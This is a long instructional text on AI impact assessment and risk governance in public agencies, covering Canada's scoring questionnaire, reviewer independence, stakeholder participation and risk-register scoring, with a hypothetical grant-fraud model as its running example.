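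An agency must test a high-impact system before release, write an impact assessment and monitor the results. It must also train the operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them.

Whether a system falls within the definition depends largely on how an agency reads "principal basis". If staff treat the output as one factor among several, the agency might conclude that the system is not covered. Canada's wider rules also cover systems that only support a decision.

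### Sorting by score

Canadian federal departments score each system using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (safeguards and consultation). Departments complete it when design begins and again before launch, and publish the final results.

The rules would cover the grant agency's model if the agency were Canadian, because they apply to any system that assesses a client as part of an official decision. The last column below contains invented scores for the model.

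| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Grant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The agency's raw score of 98 is 58% of the maximum. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a project earns at least 80% of those points, its raw score drops by 15%; otherwise the score doesn't change.

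The resulting percentage puts the project in one of four levels. The table below shows the current score bands. Its rules on reviewers come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and its other requirements come from the 2023 version of the government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Some details may now be stricter, because the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

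| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with separate reports |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
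| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The grant model's raw score of 58% puts it at Level III. If the agency earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), the deduction would lower the model's score to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which is Level II. With 61 points, the model would stay at Level III. A single point, perhaps for one extra safeguard, could therefore determine whether the department's top official has to approve the model. Any project with a raw score between 51% and about 59% can drop from Level III to Level II in this way.

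Even at Level III, the requirement for a human decision might not help honest applicants much. Agency staff already decide every application they check, so the agency could say it complies. But the harm to honest applicants comes from the delay, which the model causes by selecting them for checks. Reviewers should ask which step harms people and whether a person makes the decision at that step.

### Problems with adding up points

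The scoring system distinguishes between degrees of risk and can cover uses that nobody thought to list, but low scores in some areas can offset a serious problem in another. Impact is worth at most 52 of the 169 points (31%), while data is worth up to 55. A project with the worst possible answers about its effects on people, and no points elsewhere, would be at Level II. Such a harmful system would probably score points in other areas too, but an organisation designing its own questionnaire should add an override, so that one answer indicating severe or irreversible harm leads to a full review.

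The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the team earns no points for safeguards it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, it gives a project a lower risk score when the team knows less. When design begins, the grant agency has no test results and cannot know that its model will wrongly flag 15.0% of honest second-language applicants. If it gave the lowest answer on enough questions to lose 14 points, its raw score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the model would be at Level II even without safeguards. An unknown risk should count as a high one until the team has evidence.

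The score also depends on which effects the team considers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage claims work give it a raw score of 30, at Level I, so it needed no peer review or public notice. That assessment used an older version of the questionnaire and may well have been right. But the grant agency could wrongly get a similar result if its team described the model as a way to organise staff workload and forgot the people whose payments would be late.

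The questionnaire keeps changing. In an earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the maximum raw score was 126, and the sections on the system and the algorithm had three questions in total, compared with 18 now. An organisation comparing old and new projects therefore needs to use percentages or levels rather than raw scores, and even these will mean slightly different things in different versions.

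### Whether promised safeguards should reduce scrutiny

Canada's 15% deduction is defensible. Two systems with the same purpose can carry different risks if people can appeal against only one of them, and a score that left this out would be the same for both. The deduction also gives teams a reason to plan safeguards early, when they are cheapest to build.

But safeguards are only plans when design begins. An organisation reviews a project partly to find out whether its safeguards work, so a promise to build them is a poor reason to review it less. In the grant agency's case, the deduction would remove the need for the deputy head's approval, which is one of the last chances to ask whether the promised bias test took place.

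Canada's process has some protection against this. The assessment before launch has to describe the system as the department built it, and the public can read the results. A department also can't lower its level just by carrying out the measures that level requires; it has to complete a new assessment. But the department answers the questions itself both times. At Level II and above, peer reviewers check the answers and confirm the level before continuing their review. Level I has no such check, though a score that is too low does the most damage there.

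A project can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a team with full marks on everything else would score 67, or 87%, well above the threshold. This is still an improvement on the earlier version, in which consultation was worth 2 of 46 points.

It would be safer to leave safeguards out of triage and count them in the review. The raw score would then determine how closely reviewers look at a project, and reviewers would take into account safeguards that had passed their tests when deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Teams would still benefit from good safeguards, because their projects would be more likely to pass. Reviewers could also review a system less often after a year of good results.

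### A combined procedure

An organisation can use a list to catch obvious cases and a score for everything else. One workable sequence is:

1. When a team proposes a project, someone outside the team checks its purpose against a list of uses that always need a full review, such as decisions about benefits, jobs or medical care.
2. If the use isn't on the list, the team fills in a scored questionnaire. It gets no credit for safeguards it has yet to build, and unknown risks receive the highest score.
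3. An answer that indicates severe or irreversible harm leads to a full review, whatever the total.
4. The outside person reads the answers and can raise the level of review but not lower it.
5. The organisation repeats the process before release, and reviews a random sample of the projects that it let through.

The grant model would go to full review at the first step, so it would not matter whether its score was 49.3% or 58%. The questionnaire would matter more for a less obvious project, such as a chatbot that explains the application form. The chatbot might look harmless until someone asks what happens if a wrong answer causes an applicant to miss a deadline.

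### The team, an internal board or outsiders

The organisation then has to decide who will review each project. Reviewers need enough expertise to understand the system, enough independence to criticise it and enough access to check what the team tells them. Someone also needs the power to stop the project. No single group is likely to have all four.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Access | Power to stop |
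|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | Knows the system best, but may know little about law or the people affected | None | Complete | Can stop its own work, but has strong reasons not to |
| Internal board | Depends on its members | Partial, since members share an employer with the team | Usually good | Real if senior managers support it |
| Outside experts | The organisation can choose them to suit the project | Greater, though the organisation may pay them and choose them | Whatever the organisation allows | Usually none, but publication can put pressure on the organisation |

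Self-review is reasonable for low-risk projects, provided that someone else has checked the risk classification. The team can fix a problem on the day it finds it, while a board might not meet for a month. For riskier projects, reviewers need the team's evidence but should give less weight to the team's opinion of it.

Many organisations set up an internal board to review AI projects. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 technical staff from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible AI Governance* (2024). They found established model review systems in finance and algorithm review boards in health care. Support from senior leaders and a connection to existing review processes seemed to matter most for success, and financial pressure was the greatest obstacle. They concluded that research ethics boards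 alone are not enough to govern algorithms.

These findings come from the accounts of 17 people, many of whom had a stake in their organisation's process. The study did not measure whether the boards prevented any harm. But the point about money is plausible. A board that delays a profitable product needs the support of someone more senior than the product's manager, or its objections may become only advisory.

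Outside reviewers have less reason to protect the project. Canada's peer review guide advises departments to look for reviewers outside their own organisation, and warns that two departments that review each other's work may appear biased. Under the guide, reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. The guide allows one to three months for a typical review and recommends consulting people from the groups affected.

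The department still chooses the reviewers, and it can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. The reviewers send their report to the department, where the senior official responsible for the programme considers it before launch. Their influence comes mainly from publication, because the department has to publish the report or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. A summary is a weaker protection because the department writes it, although it has to consult the reviewers.

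Any agreement with outside reviewers should also specify what the organisation may cut from their report and when the report will be published. Cuts can remove the evidence for a criticism even if the criticism stays in, and a report published after a launch cannot influence the decision to launch.

Even a small public agency can write such terms into a contract with one or two outside experts. For the grant model, the contract could give the experts access to the model and to the wrong-flag rates for each group, and let them publish without the agency's approval. The agency could redact personal data, and details that would help people commit fraud, as long as the report marked each redaction. The report would be due before the agency decided whether to launch the model.

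If the agency bought the model from a supplier, it would have to secure this access before signing the contract, because the supplier could otherwise refuse to let the experts see how the model determines whom to flag. Canada's directive requires departments that use proprietary software to keep the right to test it and to authorise outsiders to audit it.

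## Finding and involving the people affected

Expert reviewers can measure how often a model wrongly flags people, but they may not know how a late payment affects someone who is waiting for it, or why the model flags a group of honest people. The people affected often know both. To involve them, a team identifies them, judges how much each group could lose and how easily it could object, chooses a form of involvement, and records what people said and what the team did in response.

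The Alan Turing Institute's governance framework divides this work into two linked procedures. In the Stakeholder Engagement Process, a team decides whom to involve and how. In the Stakeholder Impact Assessment, the team examines the system's likely effects with their help. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* and *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (both Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) explain the procedures in that order.

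### Listing who is affected

The team starts by reviewing documents such as the business case. It describes the system, its setting and its data, and then lists everyone who may affect the system or be affected by it.

A list of a system's users leaves out other people it could affect. In a training exercise that Leslie and colleagues wrote for civil servants, a council wants a model to find sites for affordable housing. Only the council's planners would use the model, but it could mark a restaurant owner's premises or a community garden that a 17-year-old helps to run as suitable for housing.

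One way to find the people a system affects is to trace the effects of its output until they no longer make a difference to anyone. When the grant model flags an honest applicant, the payment is late, so the landlord may not get the rent and the applicant's children may go without something. An advice charity gets more calls. Someone who hears about the delays may decide not to apply, and so never appear in the agency's data.

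The team also looks for characteristics that could make the harm worse. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine, including age, disability and race. Leslie and colleagues add "vulnerability factors", circumstances outside the legal list such as insecure housing. Language is not one of the nine, although it is often linked to national or ethnic origin, which the Act covers under race. A team that used only the legal list might never check whether the rate of wrong flags differs by language.

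Next, the team considers how its members' backgrounds limit what they notice, which social scientists call "positionality". If nobody on the grant team has applied for help in a second language, it needs to learn from people outside the team who have. Hiring one junior developer with that experience may not be enough. Leslie and colleagues warn that a diverse team is unlikely to use its members' insights if those members have no say in decisions.

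### Exposure and the ability to object

Project managers often sort stakeholders on a grid of power against interest. They work closely with people who have a lot of both, keep powerful but uninterested people satisfied, and keep people informed who are interested but have little power. They spend the least effort on those with little of either.

This is a sensible way to predict who might block a project, but it would probably put second-language applicants in the box that gets the least effort. They have little power over the grant agency, and they would score low on interest because most have never heard of the model.

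A better grid for ethical work plots people's exposure to harm against their ability to object. Exposure depends on how likely, severe and hard to reverse the harm would be. People can object more easily if they know about the system, can tell when it has affected them, have the time and language skills to complain, and can go elsewhere.

| | Can object easily | Can hardly object |
|---|---|---|
| **High exposure** | Consult them directly and answer their objections in writing | Start here: seek them out, pay for their time and give them a share in decisions |
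| **Low exposure** | Listen, but don't give their views extra weight because they are influential | Inform them, and check that their exposure really is low |

The grant agency might place its stakeholders as follows.

| Group | Exposure | Ability to object | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest second-language applicants | High: the model flags 15.0% of them, and a delay can cost them the rent | Low: they may not know that a model chose them, and no other agency offers the grant | Involves them first, and in most depth |
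| Other honest applicants | Fairly high: the same delay, for 7.5% of them | Moderate: they can complain in their first language | Consults them |
| People too worried to apply | Unknown | Very low: the agency doesn't know who they are | Looks for them through advice charities |
| Staff who check applications | Moderate: their work changes | High: they see their managers every day | Consults them |
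| Finance director | Low | High | Listens |

These ratings are the team's guesses until it has spoken to the people affected. The team should rate an unknown exposure as high and revise the table after each round of involvement.

### How much say to give people

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens over the result. Arnstein had worked on citizen participation at the US housing department, and took her examples from federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes.

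On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings and committees to win people over or to "cure" them of their supposed failings. Arnstein groups the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. People may hear about a plan, comment on it or even sit on an advisory board, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens gain real power only on the top three rungs, where they can negotiate in a partnership, hold most of the seats under delegated power, or run the programme under citizen control.

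Leslie and colleagues use four levels, which roughly match the upper six rungs.

| Level | Nearest rungs | What it costs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Informing | Writing, translation and distribution | What people do themselves, such as whether they appeal |
| Consult | Consultation, placation | Some weeks of surveys, interviews or focus groups, with interpreters | Details that the team has left open, if it chooses to listen |
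| Partner | Partnership | Months of regular meetings, training for participants and slower decisions | The questions the team asks, its fairness requirement and the design |
| Empower | Delegated power, citizen control | A standing panel or a jury with its own evidence, and the organisation's control over the result | Whether the project goes ahead |

An online survey is cheap, but it misses people without internet access, and its questions limit what people can say. Focus groups can reveal problems the team hadn't thought of, although a few confident speakers may dominate. In a citizens' jury, 12 to 24 people discuss one issue for two to seven days. Three focus groups of eight people, each meeting for two hours, would take 48 hours of participants' time for the grant agency's project, while a jury of 20 meeting for four days would take 80 days.

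The same method can give people more or less power, depending on how it is used. Leslie and colleagues list the citizens' jury as a way to empower people, but Arnstein would probably call it placation if the agency could ignore the jury's verdict.

A jury that represents all applicants may also be the wrong group to ask. If the agency drew 20 honest applicants at random, about four would have applied in a second language, and there is a 52% chance that the model would have wrongly flagged none of those four. The agency would do better to recruit second-language applicants whose payments have already been delayed by a manual check. It may need to pay them, provide childcare and transport, and meet them somewhere they already go.

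Participants also need to know what they could ask for. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists. Most did not know their options, and she suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, if the grant agency asked applicants only about the wording of its letters, they would comment on the wording, so it should tell them that it could also speed up the checks, pay part of the grant during a check, or do without the model.

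### When to ask, and what to write down

Leslie and colleagues place the impact assessment at three points, and applicants can change different things at each.

| Assessment | Questions for the team | What grant applicants could change |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Is AI the right solution? Is the definition of the outcome it predicts fair and widely acceptable? | Whether the agency builds a model, and whether honest mistakes on the form count as fraud in the training data |
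| Before release | Do the trained model's purpose, design and test results still fit the first assessment? Have new concerns come up? | The limit on wrong flags, the time limit for checks, and the release itself |
| After release | Has the system done unexpected harm, and how can the team put it right? | Repayment of costs, retraining or withdrawal |

Applicants can influence some decisions only early on, such as how the agency defines fraud. Someone who writes in a second language may misread a question and give a wrong answer in good faith. If the agency's records treat this as fraud, the model will learn to flag people who misread questions. A focus group could point this out in an afternoon, but once the model is trained, the agency would have to go back through the records to correct it.

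The assessment template has spaces for the date, the team members involved and the outsiders they consulted. The team also sets dates for the next public consultation and reassessment. To show what resulted from the consultation, the agency also needs a record of each point people raised.

| What applicants said | Response | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated documents go in as a second upload, so the system records the first as incomplete | Accepted: correct the records and retrain the model | The error makes honest people look suspicious | Data manager |
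| Letters about checks give no end date, so people can't plan their rent | Accepted: a limit of ten working days, stated in every letter | Applicants can warn their landlords | Head of payments |
| The agency should drop the model and check at random | Rejected | Random checks would catch about 80 frauds a year instead of 480 | Executive on the project board |

An expert could study the data for a long time without discovering the problem with translated documents. The record should also include the rejected suggestion and the reason for rejecting it, so that applicants can challenge that reason. They might reply that it doesn't account for the 392 extra second-language applicants whom the model delays each year.

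### What companies do in practice

Few commercial teams involve people in this way. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared guidance with practice in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involvement as a way to give people more power over decisions, and 22 as a way to anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey answers concerned a particular system that the respondent had worked on.

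The practitioners involved people mostly to make a better product. Their motives included understanding stakeholders' needs (58%) and improving usability (48%), but only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say. They most often involved typical users (58%) and seldom involved anyone else outside the company, even people they knew the system affected.

| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects it | Practitioners who involved it |
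|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Among teams whose systems affected the public, at most about one in seven involved the public. Kallina and colleagues also found no significant link between whether a system affected a group and whether the team involved that group. But only about five respondents had involved the public, so the test could easily have missed a real link.

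Involvement also came late. The usual methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which take place after a team has normally settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective together with its users or other people affected. Eight saw possible conflicts between what stakeholders might say and their company's commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and said management cared only about the damage to the company's reputation.

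The survey volunteers knew it was about stakeholder involvement, and they were mostly men in the UK. People interested in the subject probably involve stakeholders more than their colleagues do, so the real gap may be wider. Profit is unlikely to be the only cause. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 academic articles about software that researchers developed with outsiders' help, and most of those projects also gave the outsiders no influence over the core objectives.

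Part of the problem may be who decides whom to involve. Developers helped decide in 44% of cases, senior executives and company lawyers in 35% each, and people responsible for ethics in only 14%. Kallina and colleagues want the law to require an assessment at the start of a project, including an account of how the developers agreed on the project's objective with the affected communities. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires much less.

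### A summary that people can read

People can't comment usefully on a system they don't understand, and full impact assessments are often long and technical. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a short alternative. The card lists the system's purpose, its risk level under the EU AI Act, its benefits, its risks and safeguards, the data it uses and where to complain. Twelve people in three focus groups helped decide what to include.

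The researchers then tested the card online with 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public matched to the population by age, sex and race. Each participant read the card for one of two supermarket systems and a full report on the other. One system recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

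| | Email score: card | Email score: report | Average time: card | Average time: report | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s | 70% |
| Developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s | 58% |

A one-point improvement on a five-point scale is large, and participants took less time to achieve it. But the scorers gave credit for mentioning risks and safeguards, which the card sets out under clear headings, so some participants may have done better just by following its layout. Some also found the card too simple for a complex decision. The study did not examine whether an organisation would take more notice of the better emails.

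For the grant agency, the main limitation is that Bogucka and colleagues recruited only in the United States so that participants would be native English speakers. An early version of the card also required the reading level of a 16- or 17-year-old. The agency would have to translate its card and test it with second-language applicants. It should also give risks as counts, which research suggests are easier to understand for people who struggle with numbers. For example, the agency could write that 15 in every 100 honest people who apply in a second language wait for a check, compared with 7 or 8 in every 100 other honest applicants.

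### Consultation without influence

Even well-informed people may find that their views make no difference. Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power lets officials "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials drew up a proposal without residents, then presented it to 300 of them at a meeting, as an example of "participation in planning". They asked for a show of hands on items that hardly anyone would oppose, such as a health clinic.

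Arnstein also gives an example of consultation that worked. Planners in Denver thought poor residents needed consumer education classes because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their cheques. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents had no formal power over the plan, so the result depended on the planners' willingness to listen.

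An organisation can rely less on goodwill by making binding commitments before a consultation and publishing its responses afterwards. Before the first focus group, the grant agency could publish a list of what is open to change and promise not to launch the model if it breaks the 1.25 limit on the ratio of wrong-flag rates. That promise would make it harder to relax the limit after a bad test. Within a month of the consultation, the agency could publish every point participants raised, along with its response, and let them add their own account if they thought the summary was unfair.

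These measures answer only part of Arnstein's criticism. The agency writes the commitments itself and may choose ones it expects to meet. It can also reject every suggestion and publish a polite reason for doing so. A commitment is binding only if someone else can enforce it, such as a funder that can withhold money. People may also oppose the whole project, as welfare recipients did when Amsterdam consulted them about a fraud model. A promise about how often people will be wrongly flagged does not answer that objection. If the agency has already decided to launch, it should tell applicants that it is informing them, not consulting them.

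### When groups disagree

Involving more people also reveals conflicts between them. Suppose the grant agency adjusts its model to meet the 1.25 limit, while staff still make 4,000 checks and catch 480 frauds. The delays would then move from one group of honest applicants to the other. (The earlier ceiling of 9.4% for second-language applicants assumed that the rate for everyone else would stay at 7.5%.)

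| Honest applicants delayed | Draft model | Adjusted model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language applicants | 1,176 (15.0%) | 838 (10.7%) | −338 |
| All others | 2,344 (7.5%) | 2,682 (8.6%) | +338 |
| Total | 3,520 | 3,520 | 0 |

Leslie and colleagues suggest considering both consequences and principles in such a conflict. The number of delays is the same in both cases, so the agency has to find out how a delay affects each group. If checks take longer when staff need an interpreter, the adjusted model would reduce total waiting time. Even if it did not, the principle that honest people should not wait more often because of their language would support the adjusted model.

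They also recommend open discussion in which everyone affected can take part without pressure and people give their real reasons. They admit that actual discussions seldom meet this standard because powerful people steer them. Arnstein saw this happen in a neighbourhood of Providence, Rhode Island, that was half black and half white. Officials planned four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical explanation that most residents did not understand, and they accepted the plan. The grant agency could reduce this risk by paying for an adviser who works for the applicants and can question its data manager.

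If the groups can't agree after discussion, a vote would be a poor way to decide, because second-language applicants are outnumbered four to one. If each group had a veto, they could block every option, including improvements to the current system. Someone with authority has to decide, ideally a gatekeeper with no stake in the launch. That person should hear from both groups, apply the limits the agency set beforehand, and publish the reasons for the decision. Discrimination law still applies, whatever the groups agree to. Applicants who lose should be able to take their case to someone outside the agency, such as an ombudsman.

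The gatekeeper should also expect disagreement within each group. Arnstein cautions that neither the powerless nor the powerful are a single bloc. Some second-language applicants might want a phone call so they can clear up a suspicious answer within a day, while others might be frightened by a call from a government office. The agency could let each applicant choose between a call and a letter.

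## Building and scoring the risk register

The grant agency's risk register should include the problems that applicants pointed out, such as the one with translated documents. Applicants won't think of everything, so the team also has to look for risks itself, describe each one precisely and score it. It then has to decide which harms it will refuse to accept, whatever their score.

### Finding the risks

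A question bank is a set of questions about possible problems, from which an assessor picks those that suit a project. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built an early one, *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023), from five existing frameworks, including Canada's scored questionnaire and the NIST framework. They condensed 382 questions into 293 and assigned each to one of three levels. For example, an executive might answer whether all users can understand the system's output, a manager whether the team planned for this from the start, and a developer whether the team tried the simplest model that would work.

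*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers tried the questions on eight research projects that used AI, in fields such as food, health and energy. In January and February 2023, an assessor interviewed one to four members of each team for 90 minutes, asking three to five questions on each of eight ethical principles. The researchers entered the risks in a register and scored them for probability and impact on a 3-by-3 matrix. A few months later, they went back to the teams with more detailed questions.

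The interviews uncovered risks that teams had missed. For example, the leader of a drug discovery project had not considered who would own the intellectual property in chemical formulas that partner universities stored. Across the projects, accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what. Contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision, seemed to be a low risk. That may be true of early scientific research, but the question bank had only four questions on contestability and 36 on accountability. The grant agency would need to write more contestability questions of its own.

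Some participants found the questions excessive, or irrelevant to their project's stage. Lee and colleagues later cut the bank to 245 questions and matched each one to a stage of development. They also warn that yes/no questions can encourage box-ticking, so an assessor should ask for evidence. The people who built the bank also ran the trial, and they had no comparison group, so an experienced assessor might have found just as much without the bank.

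Question banks mostly contain problems that someone has already thought of. A workshop is a better way to find effects that are particular to one project. In an exercise called the Futures Wheel, participants write the system in the middle of a board and ask what would happen next, then what would follow from each answer, for three rounds. For the grant model, one chain might be:

1. Staff learn that the applications the model picks are six times as likely to be fraudulent, and become suspicious of everyone it picks.
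2. They ask honest applicants for more documents, and some applicants give up.
3. The agency records those people as frauds prevented, and trains the next model on the records.

In another exercise, Empathy Mapping, participants choose one affected person and write down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.

### Whether AI should help

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested whether AI improves these workshops. Fifty-four people worked in ten teams. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four discussed a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an AI tool that could offer hints, refine ideas, sort them into groups and look up real incidents. Raters who worked in law or AI engineering then scored every benefit, risk and mitigation, with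 five raters per item.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, risks and mitigations | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Uniqueness of risks to the system (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

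For the chatbot, teams with AI had 48% more ideas, and the ideas were better on most measures. For the kidney system, teams with AI also had more ideas (22% more according to the paper, although its own counts work out to 41%), but only the uniqueness of the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations improved significantly. Govers and colleagues think the tool works best when a team knows the subject well enough to build on its suggestions.

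An early version of the tool added its own ideas every five to seven minutes, and participants found it intrusive and patronising. They preferred to think for themselves first, then use the AI to group ideas or to help when they were stuck. In the final workshops, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The risks it suggested mostly concerned the model's capabilities, while participants suggested more long-term and systemic ones. One participant admitted that the team was less critical of the tool's answers when time was short.

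With only ten teams, each combination of topic, exercise and AI use had a single team, so one talkative group could account for much of any difference in results. The chatbot teams that used AI also felt more confident and less anxious, which isn't necessarily good if it leads people to stop looking for risks sooner. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time of the mid-2025 workshops, and a newer model might do better on the kidney topic.

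The grant agency's system also depends on specialist knowledge, such as how staff handle translated documents. So the agency's staff and applicants should write down their own ideas before consulting an AI, and leave time to check its suggestions.

### Past incidents and chains of events

Records of past incidents can remind a team of harms it would otherwise forget, but they are a poor guide to how likely a harm is. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risks, uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. It gives the highest likelihood score, 5, to the quarter of problem types with the most reports. However, the number of reports also depends on how many systems of each kind exist and what journalists find interesting. A late grant payment rarely makes the news, so it would probably get a low score. Complaints and appeals filed with the agency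 would be better evidence.

Safety engineers start by separating a hazard from the harm it may cause. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that a hazard has only the potential for harm, while an accident results in harm, and that a risk matrix, strictly speaking, applies to accidents. For the grant agency, a shortage of interpreters is a hazard, and an applicant's eviction after a long check is the equivalent of an accident.

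The next task is to estimate how likely the hazard is to lead to the harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts a method in which assessors split a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. In the grant agency's case, the calculation might be:

| Step | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags an honest second-language applicant | 15.0% | Test results |
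| The check then takes more than four weeks | 10% | Last year's records |
| The delay then leads to an eviction notice | 5% | An advice charity's estimate |
| All three | 0.075% | |

Among 7,840 honest second-language applicants, this comes to about six eviction notices a year. The third estimate is the weakest. A true figure of 1% would mean about one notice a year, and 10% would mean about 12. The method therefore includes a log where assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the answer depends on each assumption.

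The steps may also be related. If the applicants who wait longest for an interpreter also tend to have the least money, the 5% should be higher for them than for people whose checks are quick.

### Wording an entry

No one can act on a one-word entry such as "bias". In their workshops, Govers and colleagues told participants that "mental health" was too vague a risk for a chatbot, because a developer would not know what to change. "Sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough to suggest a remedy.

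A useful entry contains a cause, an event and a consequence for a named group. An entry might read, "Because staff have to wait for interpreters, a check may take more than four weeks, so an honest second-language applicant cannot pay the rent." The cause helps the team decide where to act. The team can count the event and should score the consequence for impact. If nobody knows the cause, the entry should name someone who will find out.

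Treatments can create risks that need their own entries. The agency promised applicants that each check would take no more than ten working days. If staff can't find an interpreter in time, they might reject the application to meet the deadline, which would be worse for the applicant than a long check.

### The UK government's toolkit

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is an example of a complete scoring system. It includes questions for finding risks, a workbook for recording them and a dashboard for summarising them. Government departments can use it with their existing registers. A team with technical, legal and other expertise identifies risks in nine categories, shown here with examples from the grant model.

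| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Financial | Interpreters cost more than the agency budgeted |
| Legal and regulatory compliance | The model unlawfully discriminates by national origin |
| Transparency and explainability | Applicants do not know that a model selected them |
| Fairness | The model flags honest second-language applicants twice as often as others |
| Accountability and governance | Nobody has the authority to suspend the model |
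| Contestability and redress | The complaints form is only in English |
| Technical robustness | A new application form changes the data and causes more wrong flags |
| Security | Someone steals the applicants' fraud scores |
| People and the environment | A long check leads to an eviction |

The questions in each category are specific. One fairness question is whether any variable in the data could stand in for a protected characteristic. In the grant model, the time an applicant takes to fill in the form might be such a variable.

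The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two scores. It can estimate likelihood from past data, tests of the model, expert judgement or trials with users. The table shows the likelihood bands and some of the impact measures.

| Level | Likelihood | Financial loss to the organisation | Delay in access to a service | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
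| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours | £1,000–£5,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours | £5,000–£20,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours | £20,000–£100,000 |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours | Over £100,000 |

If a risk has several outcomes, the team can weight them or use the highest impact score. The team consults experts and stakeholders about effects that are hard to measure, such as a loss of public trust.

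These levels suit some services better than others. Any delay of more than a day is "catastrophic", which might be right for an emergency service, but it gives a two-day wait for a grant the same score as a two-month wait. The cost measure also doesn't specify whether the cost is per person or in total. If each of the 1,176 second-language applicants delayed by the draft model paid a landlord a £40 late fee, the cost per person would be level 1, or "negligible", but the total of £47,040 would be level 4.

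Likelihood is also ambiguous. Any one honest second-language applicant has a 0.075% chance of getting an eviction notice because of the model, which is level 1. But the chance that at least one of the 7,840 gets one within a year is about 99.7% if the cases are independent, which is level 5. An ethical register should generally use the chance that anyone suffers the harm, and also record how many people will probably suffer it. Otherwise, a system that affects millions could harm thousands and still have a likelihood score of 1.

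### Risk appetite and treatment

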